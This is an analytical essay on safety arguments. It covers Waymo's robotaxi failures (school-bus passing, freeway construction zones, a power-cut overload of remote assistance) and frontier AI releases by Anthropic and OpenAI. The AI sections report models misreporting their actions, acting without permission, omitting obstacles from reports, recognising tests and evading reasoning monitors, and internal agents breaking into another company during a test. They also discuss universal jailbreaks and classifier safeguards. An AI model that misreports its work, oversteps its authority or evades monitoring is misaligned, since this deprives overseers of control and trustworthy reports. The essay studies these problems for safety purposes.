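Waymo's main argument is its crash record. For each type of outcome, the company compares its crashes per million miles driven with nobody at the wheel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, which come largely from police-reported crashes. On the figures given earlier, its cars have 0.28 crashes that deploy an airbag per million miles, 83% fewer than the human benchmark of 1.63. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* cites the company's claims of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. A spokesperson told The Independent that Waymo's cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

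The trend has some outside support. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and found that the crash rate per million miles is falling.

Waymo's chief safety officer also told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, that none of the incidents had led to a collision, and that he was confident the cars do better than human drivers (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). In the recall report, Waymo said that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while a car drove past a bus.

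The comparison with human drivers is plausible because human drivers in Austin often pass stopped school buses. They used to commit 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year and still commit a little over 7,000, or about 195 a week over a school year of about 36 weeks. Waymo's 1.5 violations a week in autumn 2025 were about 0.8% of the total, so its cars did better than average only if they made up more than 0.8% of the traffic that met stopped buses. After the fix, that threshold was closer to 0.3%.

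In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

Even if Waymo's cars are better than the average driver, a defect in their software is present in every car with that release until the company removes it. A good fix, likewise, corrects thousands of cars within days. A ticket affects only one driver, though the assistant police chief told The Texas Tribune that people tend not to reoffend.

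### A good average and a false claim

Waymo's crash statistics could be accurate while the claim about school buses was false. At two million miles a week, the fleet drives about 104 million miles a year. If its cars had injured one child a year while passing stopped school buses, the fleet's injury rate would have risen by about 0.01 per million miles, a change nobody would notice in the statistics. The violations that did occur hurt nobody, so they added nothing to the injury rate.

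Averages also let good performance in one situation offset poor performance in another. A car that avoids many crashes at junctions can have a poor record at school buses and still be safer than human drivers overall. That may be the right way to measure safety for public policy. A safety case, however, contains separate claims about separate hazards, because fixing one does nothing for the others and because different people bear the risk, so children getting off a bus gain little from safer left turns elsewhere.

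The argument that the sensors kept working has a similar gap. Drivers have to stop for school buses because a child can step out from behind one without warning. At 20 mph, a car covers about nine metres in a second. Even a sensor that works perfectly can't detect a child hidden behind the bus, so the safeguard in that situation is to stay stopped, which the car did not do.

### What a pause would have cost

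The district asked for eight hours and ten minutes without Waymo cars on each school day, including both rush hours. That adds up to about 41 hours, nearly a quarter of the week.

A full pause might have made the roads somewhat less safe. Suppose Waymo drove 100,000 miles a week in Austin during those hours (an invented figure), and human drivers had made the same trips and crashed at the benchmark rate. The difference of 1.35 airbag crashes per million miles would have meant one extra crash about every seven weeks, or about two over the 14 school weeks in which the updated cars passed seven buses. On these assumptions, a full pause could have done more harm than good, which is probably the best argument for Waymo's refusal. The argument requires that the benchmark be right for those streets at those hours, and that passengers would have switched to cars instead of staying at home.

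But Waymo had more than two options. It could have asked the district for its bus routes and kept its cars off those streets around pickup times. It could also have made each car wait until the bus had left, whatever the remote assistant answered, though this would have blocked some lanes behind parked buses. Either measure would have been far less disruptive than losing 41 hours a week, and would have covered much of the risk.

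Waymo has accepted larger restrictions for other hazards. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars drove into a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. That one event led the company to restrict driving wherever and whenever such floods were likely, starting the same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Floods are easier to avoid than school buses, since weather forecasts and maps show where they are likely and few trips depend on those roads in a storm. Buses stop on ordinary streets every school day, so avoiding them would disrupt more trips. This may explain why Waymo responded differently, but it does not make the claim about buses any better supported.

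### How Waymo decides what to release

Waymo has published the method behind its safety case but not the full case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), written by its staff, sets the absence of unreasonable risk as the overall goal and divides hazards into those that come from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour, and operations in service. The paper treats a decision to release software as a prediction about risk, which the company has to keep checking against what happens on the road.

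The school-bus incidents involved more than one of these layers. Waymo's recall addressed a defect in driving behaviour, while the wrong answer given by a person in Michigan was a failure of operations. An argument that treats each layer separately could miss the combined failure, where the software refers an uncertain case to a person who answers wrongly.

According to the recall filings, the Field Safety Committee meets soon after an incident and can order a fix or restrict driving. The Safety Board reviews the incident later and decides whether to issue a recall. Its review of the school-bus case included data on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Comparing the robotaxis with human drivers helps in judging how serious a defect is, but it can't show whether the defect has been fixed.

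California's DMV approved an expanded operational design domain for Waymo's cars on 21 November 2025, as Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records. The Austin district had made its demand the day before.

### The same sequence on freeways

Waymo's trouble with roadworks followed a similar course, except that Waymo restricted operation early. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April 2026 when cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

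In November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred the company from all California freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the agency acted because the incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that new corrections work.

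Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that this could change routes and make rides longer and more expensive. The service still runs on surface streets.

### Where the investigations stand

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to The Straits Times, the agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

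NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents it counted came after the fix suggests that citations show only part of the problem. If the agency's list includes Austin's 19 early violations, at least 20 incidents followed the fix, and only about seven of those appear in Austin's public count. The agency has not released the total, as the blog Bot Mutiny points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The finding does not mean that the fix made things worse, because the period after it was several times longer than the period before.

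The NTSB opened its own investigation in January and later added the 25 March incident, according to Talk1370. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between early 2027 and early 2028.

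## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused the same problem for hundreds of Waymo's cars in one evening. The earlier school-bus incidents, for which Waymo had finished installing a fix about a month before, had each involved a single car. The cars' software could cross a junction with dead traffic lights, but it sometimes requested confirmation from a person, and too many cars sent requests at once.

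### From noon to the next day

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark, streets gridlocked, and the city advised residents to stay home. Most of the timeline comes from the account Waymo (2026) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. The two messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

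- 12 noon: some traffic lights are out. For the first few hours, Waymo notices no particular trouble.
- 3 p.m.: Waymo starts calling cars back because some of its own facilities have lost power.
- 5 p.m.: requests to remote staff rise far above their usual number.
- 5:46 p.m.: the mayor texts that a Waymo car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire.
- 5:55 p.m.: Waymo suspends its service.
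- 8:24 p.m.: Mawakana replies that all the reported locations are clear.
- Next day: service resumes, except where the power is still out.

Waymo's cars made more than 7,000 crossings at dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Many of these could have been at the same junctions, so the number of junctions without power was probably much smaller.

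Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", about two per car on average. The CPUC uses this term for stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Some of the stops had causes other than the power cut, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority mistakes stops for cars when it writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other cases, 63 by the authority's count.

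At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo's good crash record doesn't reflect the harm caused by delaying emergency services.

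Accounts differ on when the trouble began. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said that problems with the cars started "almost immediately" when the power went out, while Waymo dates the surge in requests to 5 p.m. Both may be right, because a few stuck cars can be a serious problem for a dispatcher long before they stand out in a company's totals.

### One pool of staff for every car

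Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In uncertain cases, a car sends a request to a remote assistant, who gives advice but doesn't drive. The car waits for the answer, which normally arrives within seconds, and then crosses.

The assistants work from a single pool, and a free assistant takes the next request they are trained to handle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. A small pool is enough if the cars need help at different times. Suppose each car needs an assistant 1% of the time (an invented figure), so that on average 30 cars need one at any moment. If the cars' needs are independent, the probability that more than 70 cars need help at once is about one in ten billion, so a planner would conclude that 70 assistants are plenty.

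During a power cut, many cars may need help from an assistant for the same reason. If 800 cars are in the area without power and one in ten needs help at the same moment, the assistants will receive 80 requests, plus any from the rest of the fleet.

### How the wait grows

The following numbers are also invented. A city has 600 robotaxis, and the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary evening, each car asks for help once an hour, which makes 10 requests a minute, and nobody waits long. During a power cut, each car asks after every 20 minutes of driving, which makes 30 requests a minute. The backlog then grows by 10 requests a minute, and a car that asks after t minutes has to wait for all the requests ahead of it:

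wait = (30 − 20) × t / 20 = t / 2

After ten minutes, about 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes.

The formula increasingly overstates the wait as time passes, because a waiting car sends no new requests. The queue stops growing when 400 cars are still moving, because they send only 20 requests a minute. The other 200, a third of the fleet, are standing still, each for ten minutes at a time.

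In this example, requests could rise by more than half without causing long waits, so small power cuts would give little warning of what a large one would do. Waymo writes that it introduced its confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they worked well in smaller outages. Requests in those outages were below the queue's capacity, so the checks' success there didn't show how well they would work once requests exceeded it.

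The actual queue may have been worse than this. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant answers the second car in a line before the first, neither can move, so the assistants need to know which cars are blocking which. Smith thinks this is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

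### Known parts and a missing connection

Waymo's engineers knew about dark signals and requests for help, and the company knew how many assistants it employed. Thousands of successful crossings are good evidence that a car can handle a dark junction, and more would reduce the statistical uncertainty. But if the crossings happen on different days, they provide no evidence about the queue of requests for help. The planner's figure of one in ten billion is precise, but it has the same weakness because nothing in the model makes the cars ask for help at the same time.

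The power cut therefore falls between statistical and ontological uncertainty, because the model included every part but not the connection between them. Ma, Huang and colleagues would call this structural epistemic uncertainty.

Whether it was also ontological depends on what Waymo's planners had considered, and the company hasn't published its full safety case. Smith and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency planning that allows for overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. A federal advisory committee had also recommended "break-the-glass plans for emergencies" in late 2024. For anyone who had read these proposals, this was scenario uncertainty, because only the odds were unknown.

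An overlooked connection is easier to look for than an overlooked object, because a company can list everything its cars share and ask what would make them all need each item at once. Engineers have long searched nuclear plants for common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards together.

### What else a fleet shares

Waymo has prepared for some shared failures. In letters that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) collected from robotaxi companies, Waymo says it runs four remote assistance sites, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and the others take over if one fails. This protects the fleet against losing assistants but not against a surge in requests. Waymo plans its staffing from the requests it expects by city, time of day and distance driven, so the plan is least reliable on an evening without precedent.

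The hotline and the retrieval crews rest on a similar assumption, that few cars get stuck at once. Each stuck car creates work for the remote assistants, the hotline and sometimes a crew, so all three get busy at the same time. Hotline delays also kept the city from telling Waymo where its cars were.

The cars share a mobile network too. Waymo says a car that loses contact with its remote staff can find a place to pull over on its own. That may be true of one car, but if a whole district loses its signal, dozens of cars will need space along the same kerbs. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the December outage affected cellular networks.

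Finally, the cars share depots, chargers and the road. A safety case might claim that a car low on charge returns to a depot in time, but in December some of Waymo's facilities had no power. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), Sam Gebler, who heads the local firefighters' union, says he has seen Waymo's cars travel in a long line, and that when the first one can't handle a situation, those behind it stop too.

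### Waymo's changes and the officials' demands

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had made two technical changes. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert so that staff can react sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. In the invented example, cutting requests from 30 a minute to 15 would eliminate the backlog without adding assistants.

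The second change moves some decisions from people to the software. The safety case then needs evidence that the cars cross safely without confirmation, and that somebody marks the right region and removes the mark when the power returns. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the jams would not have happened if the cars could proceed without confirmation, and he is probably right. But fewer confirmations could lead to more crashes, depending on how often an assistant stops a car from making a mistake, and outsiders can't work that out. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned refused to disclose even how often their remote staff step in, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

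The CPUC asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, for how long and why, how this had affected first responders, and what the company would do about it. Waymo claimed its stoppage figures were confidential, but released them three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more staff for emergencies. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked for a workforce that can expand quickly. He contrasted the 50-minute wait on the hotline with the 30 seconds he said a new state law allows.

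Others wanted broader requirements. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for rules requiring companies to keep backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. Koopman said that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. Waymo pointed to the fixes it had already made and told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking to address. Those fixes deal with dark traffic signals, but an earthquake could also damage roads, cut off the mobile network and bring down buildings.

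### Fireworks, another power cut and two storms

A crowd caused the next large disruption. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars stalled in the gridlock after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge, and several ran out of charge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). City buses got stuck behind them. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed, though the date of the fireworks was known in advance. Both of Waymo's technical fixes were for dead traffic lights, so neither would have helped much. The mayor then asked the state to set standards for extraordinary conditions, and to make companies prove they are ready for large crowds before they deploy their cars.

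The same month, a smaller power cut affected nearly 7,000 customers in San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service for an hour, according to PULSE's *Waymo says San Francisco service has resumed after one-hour pause* (2026), a machine-written summary of local news reports. The pause suggests that Waymo had become quicker to withdraw its cars. The episode is weak evidence that the cars now handle a blackout better, because the outage was about a twentieth the size of December's and the cars were out of service for part of it.

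On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. Waymo had monitored the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but did not pause service until about 11 a.m. One car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere in the city, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Service resumed the next morning.

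Five days later, Waymo paused service before the next storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the Bay Area pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November, and that Waymo cited official safety advice and forecasts of severe rain and unusually high tides. The company had discussed the forecast with the city for several days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

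Waymo thus went from pausing nearly an hour after its queue overflowed to pausing before the rain began. This is progress in handling storms, but power cuts and earthquakes are not forecast.

### Should a fleet pause automatically?

"Pausing" can mean refusing new trips, parking, or stopping on the spot, and some of these can do much more harm than others. In December, cars that stopped on the spot caused the trouble. A rule that stopped every car on the spot at the first sign of a blackout would have caused the same trouble sooner and on more streets.

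Refusing new trips is much safer to automate. It doesn't leave cars blocking the road, and the company can reverse it within minutes after a false alarm. It may not even reduce the number of moving cars. In the invented example, the remote staff could support 400 moving cars, and the other 200 stood still. If the company had reduced the fleet to slightly under 400 at the start, almost as many cars would have been driving, and few would have been waiting in junctions. The robotaxi company Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary.

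An automatic rule would also have stopped new rides earlier. By 3 p.m. on 20 December, Waymo knew that some of its facilities had no power, but it accepted new riders for almost three more hours. It told the supervisors that its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, and that PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic. A limit on the number of dark signals, set in advance, would not have depended on those estimates and would still have let riders finish their trips.

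Parking is harder to automate, because a few hundred cars looking for a space can cause a jam. A widely shared video from 20 December showed chaos outside a Waymo depot. Mawakana told the mayor that, given the congestion, pulling over was sometimes better than driving back to a depot. Waymo returned its cars to the depots in waves. A company could agree with the city beforehand on parking places away from fire stations and hospitals, and have staff decide which cars go where.

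Pauses also leave passengers without rides. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, and some passengers have no other way home at night. On 23 November, the city was asking people to avoid unnecessary travel anyway, so the pause probably caused them little trouble. People without cars would need the rides most in an evacuation, when the roads would also have the least room for a stalled robotaxi.

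## AI models for which no convincing safety argument was found

Cruise and Waymo found gaps in their safety arguments after their cars were on the road, whereas two developers of general-purpose AI models lacked a convincing argument before release. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer show that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could not give serious help with weapons of mass harm. It released the model with stricter safeguards and a different safety argument. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had performed badly in tests of its conduct.

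### The argument that Claude Opus 4 outgrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs the protections of a higher AI Safety Level (ASL). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy them.

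The safety argument for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was that it was far enough below the threshold for the baseline protections of ASL-2 to be sufficient. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Nobody can test directly whether a novice could build a weapon with a model's help, so the evidence came from proxy tasks. Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some of these tasks, and Anthropic expected later models to approach the threshold soon.

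Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks. Some outside red-teamers, who probe systems for weaknesses, also reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. This did not prove that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had not settled the question when it released the model. But the policy also requires stronger protections when the company has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, so the new evidence only had to undermine the old claim.

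This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the system is safe. Under it, Cruise's lack of data on how often its cars might drag someone would have been a reason to restrict the cars.

Anthropic had started preparing the stricter protections, called ASL-3, after it launched Sonnet 3.7 and before it knew whether any model would need them. Without this preparation, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or release it based on a safety argument it no longer believed. If further tests show that Opus 4 is below the threshold, the company may remove the extra protections.

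### From "cannot" to "is prevented"

The replacement argument accepts that the model may be able to help and claims that the safeguards will stop it from doing so. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets it out, roughly as follows:

- An attacker without expert knowledge would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.
- To get them, the attacker would need a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a field without making the answers much worse.
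- Such techniques are hard to find, and Anthropic will usually notice and block them quickly.
- Attackers will therefore rarely have one for long enough.

The main new safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen questions and answers and block dangerous ones. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version on the first of eight questions, but only four got past it on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. This is decent evidence that getting past it on all eight is hard. However, the classifiers in the challenge were larger than the ones Anthropic released, and they screened for chemical weapons, while the released ones initially screened only for biological weapons. Anthropic warns that the released system may be less robust than the challenge suggests.

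It also ran an automated test using attacks collected from earlier testing. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for a previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. This result is reassuring about known attacks but is much weaker evidence about new ones.

Anthropic expects a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 37 to 73 days a year. That is tolerable only if attackers need sustained help. If a short exchange were enough, a safeguard with day-long gaps would protect people much less. Anthropic acknowledges that it is uncertain whether attackers need sustained help, and that if they don't, it would be harder to be assured of the reduction in risk. The safety argument therefore depends most on this assumption about attackers, which no test of the classifiers can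 confirm.

"Cannot" is also a simpler claim to keep true than "is prevented". If a model lacks an ability, it lacks it for every user, including a thief who copies it. If safeguards hold the ability back, the developer has to close every way around them. Besides publicly known jailbreaks, Anthropic considers six other routes, among them private jailbreaks, misuse of exemptions for vetted customers, and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It calls each of them unlikely. But suppose each had a 2% chance of succeeding in a given year (an invented figure), independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeded would be:

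1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%

Six unlikely routes can add up to a risk that few people would call unlikely.

The security half of ASL-3 exists to prevent theft of the model's weights and has more than 100 controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, copying them out under this limit would take time. Anthropic can switch off its own service, as a robotaxi company can ground its fleet, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights.

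### OpenAI's two kinds of trouble

In August 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI similarly said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had critical cyber capabilities, the top level in its own risk framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Before the release, the argument was again that harm would be prevented, in this case by stronger safeguards, monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity, and limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

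The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, had a different problem, which concerned its behaviour when ordinary users gave it ordinary work. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that on 28 September OpenAI dropped its plans to launch the model in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of the Wall Street Journal's story, describes two areas in which the model was worse than its predecessor. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it exceeded its authority by continuing without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

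Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, and that the bar for releases to users is extremely high. In the remarks that Reuters and the Journal reported, she did not say what score the model needed. She explained that the line is hard to draw because a model that stops at every obstacle is lazy, while one that never stops will eventually do something its user did not authorise. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy.

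OpenAI could have tried to replace the failed argument with one about safeguards, as it had for cyberattacks, but that would probably have been difficult. A filter against weapons questions has to catch a small minority of users, whereas a model can falsely report that it has finished any task, and a filter would have to check the report against what the model had done. According to Digital Trends, the company instead decided to investigate the regression and keep refining the underlying model. This was a return to the inner loop that Burton and Herd describe.

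Withholding a model from release removes less risk than taking a car off the road, because the developer can still use the model internally. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents (models that pursue tasks by using tools on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later said that its production safeguards would have prevented this. That is some support for the safeguards, but only where the company uses them. Many of the publicly known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release.

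### What had changed by November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, in which OpenAI reports its safety tests. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want from it. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI had previously said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, but by the release of GPT-6.2 it had determined that the model had them.

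OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, and that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The first result suggests progress on one of the two problems that stopped GPT-6.1, but the omissions are worryingly similar to the other problem.

The published results compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much it improved on the version OpenAI had rejected, or whether OpenAI kept the same standard for release. "No worse than the last released model" is a usable standard, but a new model can meet it while having the same faults as the last one, and Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra was already "pretty misaligned". He also argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, since the tests become more misleading over time while the challenge grows.

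### Tests that the model recognises

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does at work. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of tasks when it thinks the task is real and in 0.1% when it thinks it is being tested (the figures are invented). If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers measure:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

The next version behaves exactly as before but recognises 99% of tests. The measured rate falls fourfold, to about 0.15%, while the rate users experience stays at 5%. A better alignment score therefore means little if evaluation awareness also rose, unless the developer can show that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

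Volkswagen engineers programmed the company's diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. AI models can also come to behave differently under test without anyone having intended it, and nobody can find this behaviour by reading the code.

Other methods used for self-driving vehicles also transfer badly to AI models. An operational design domain for a general-purpose model would have to cover nearly anything that people type. Data on failures, including catastrophic misuse, are also scarce. By the rule of three, 100 million conversations without a catastrophe are compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 100 million. For a model that has a billion conversations a month, that would allow up to 30 catastrophes a month, so the clean record is very weak evidence of safety. A conversation may also be the wrong unit, since an attacker's project could take months. Anthropic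 concedes that it cannot quantify the risk in a way grounded in real-world statistics.

Attackers also adapt, and a safeguard's failure rate can jump overnight when somebody publishes a way around it. This did not happen with the delivery robot, because the people under umbrellas were not trying to hide from it.

### Which premises to watch

In 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They borrowed two techniques from work on driverless cars, safety performance indicators and software that searches for affected claims. Their worked example was a template for arguing that a model cannot do serious damage in cyberattacks.

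Others have since argued for the same continuity. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues for it because developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and then keep changing it. This reason hardly applies to aircraft software, which engineers freeze after certification. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for safety cases that follow a model through its whole life, instead of concentrating on the decision to deploy.

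Anthropic's safeguards report contains something close to a list of premises to watch. Arranged by what might change, and with a few additions, it could look like this:

| What might change | Premise at stake | Reason for review |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The model is no more able than the tests showed | A new version, or a method that gets more out of the old one |
| User behaviour | Attackers need weeks of guidance | Experts or usage patterns suggest that less is enough |
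| Tools and access | The safeguards work in every product | A new product, or customers who may retrain the model |
| Attack methods | Universal jailbreaks are rare and short-lived | One stays public for longer than expected |

One of Anthropic's premises is that no black market pays more for a universal jailbreak than it does. Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for a report of one, or $520 an hour if a skilled person needs 50 hours to find it. If a black market paid more, people might stop reporting jailbreaks, and a month with few reports would no longer be evidence that the safeguards held. Anthropic therefore also monitors that market.

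If Anthropic learns of a meaningful change that could materially affect the argument, a designated officer has to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The company also reassesses the whole argument at least once a year, and considers the same factors before launching a new kind of model or product. These are real triggers, though the officer has a lot of room to interpret "meaningful" and "materially". The estimate of one day in five to ten could serve as a threshold, but Anthropic promises only to consider costly remedies if jailbreaks are far more common than that. It gives examples of possible responses but does not commit to any of them. Burton and Herd would restrict the system first and then revise the argument.

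Other developers had fewer procedures for handling newly discovered risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 10% for how it incorporated risks discovered after deployment. The company had committed to updating its list of risk areas at least annually, but not to analysing a new risk when monitoring revealed one.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Through monitoring, staff noticed new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from those failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. Better scores on the old tests would not have helped, because those tests had no category for what went wrong.

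### Agents that change after approval

An agent can become a different system without any change to the model. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) says that security staff have to assess a changing arrangement of model, tools, data, authority, context and human oversight.

Suppose a company approves an agent that reads its code and suggests corrections. The safety argument is that a person checks every correction before it takes effect. In March, a team lets the agent install small corrections without review to save time. In May, another team lets it read customers' emails to find bugs sooner. Each change seems reasonable to the people who make it, but together they let text from a stranger influence what the agent installs on a live system with nobody checking, and no one approved that combination.

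Testing every combination of permissions soon becomes impractical, because ten permissions that can each be on or off allow 1,024 combinations, and each additional permission doubles the number. The company can instead treat the approved list of tools and permissions as the agent's operating domain. Software can compare the current settings with that list every minute, whereas a robotaxi operator has no complete list of what is on a street. Removing a permission could be automatic, but adding one would require somebody to check which safety claims relied on its absence.

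An email or a web page can steer an agent whose permissions are exactly as approved, so checking the settings won't reveal every problem. Dykstra proposes that developers record the assumptions behind an agent's authority and track when they stop holding. He also suggests measuring "invalidation latency", roughly the time from when a change breaks an assumption to when people stop relying on it. In the example, the assumption that a person checks every correction failed in March. If somebody notices in June, the latency is three months, during which the agent may have installed thousands of corrections.

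### Developers as judges of their own arguments

Anthropic wrote its standard, interpreted it, collected the evidence and decided that the evidence was sufficient. The standard requires safeguards that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, but admits that a stricter reading could, for example, cover unlikely paths too. Its interpretation is reasonable, since the policy also provides for rapid repairs, which perfect safeguards would not need. Still, a company that wants to release a product is not the ideal interpreter of a vague rule. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that such policies are voluntary and that the United States has no binding rules for frontier AI. There were indeed no such federal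 rules when Opus 4 came out.

Both companies decided against their immediate commercial interest. OpenAI announced the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra one day before its developer conference, where it often presents new products. This is some evidence that internal standards affect decisions. But outsiders mostly hear about the safety arguments that failed, and can't see how many weak ones passed.

Outside evaluators can correct some of this. The red-teamers who found Opus 4 so different helped undermine the argument Anthropic would otherwise have used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Anthropic (2025) also had METR, a nonprofit evaluator, review its report on the risk that Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, and published the review with the report. This exercise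 was a pilot, and no release depended on the result.

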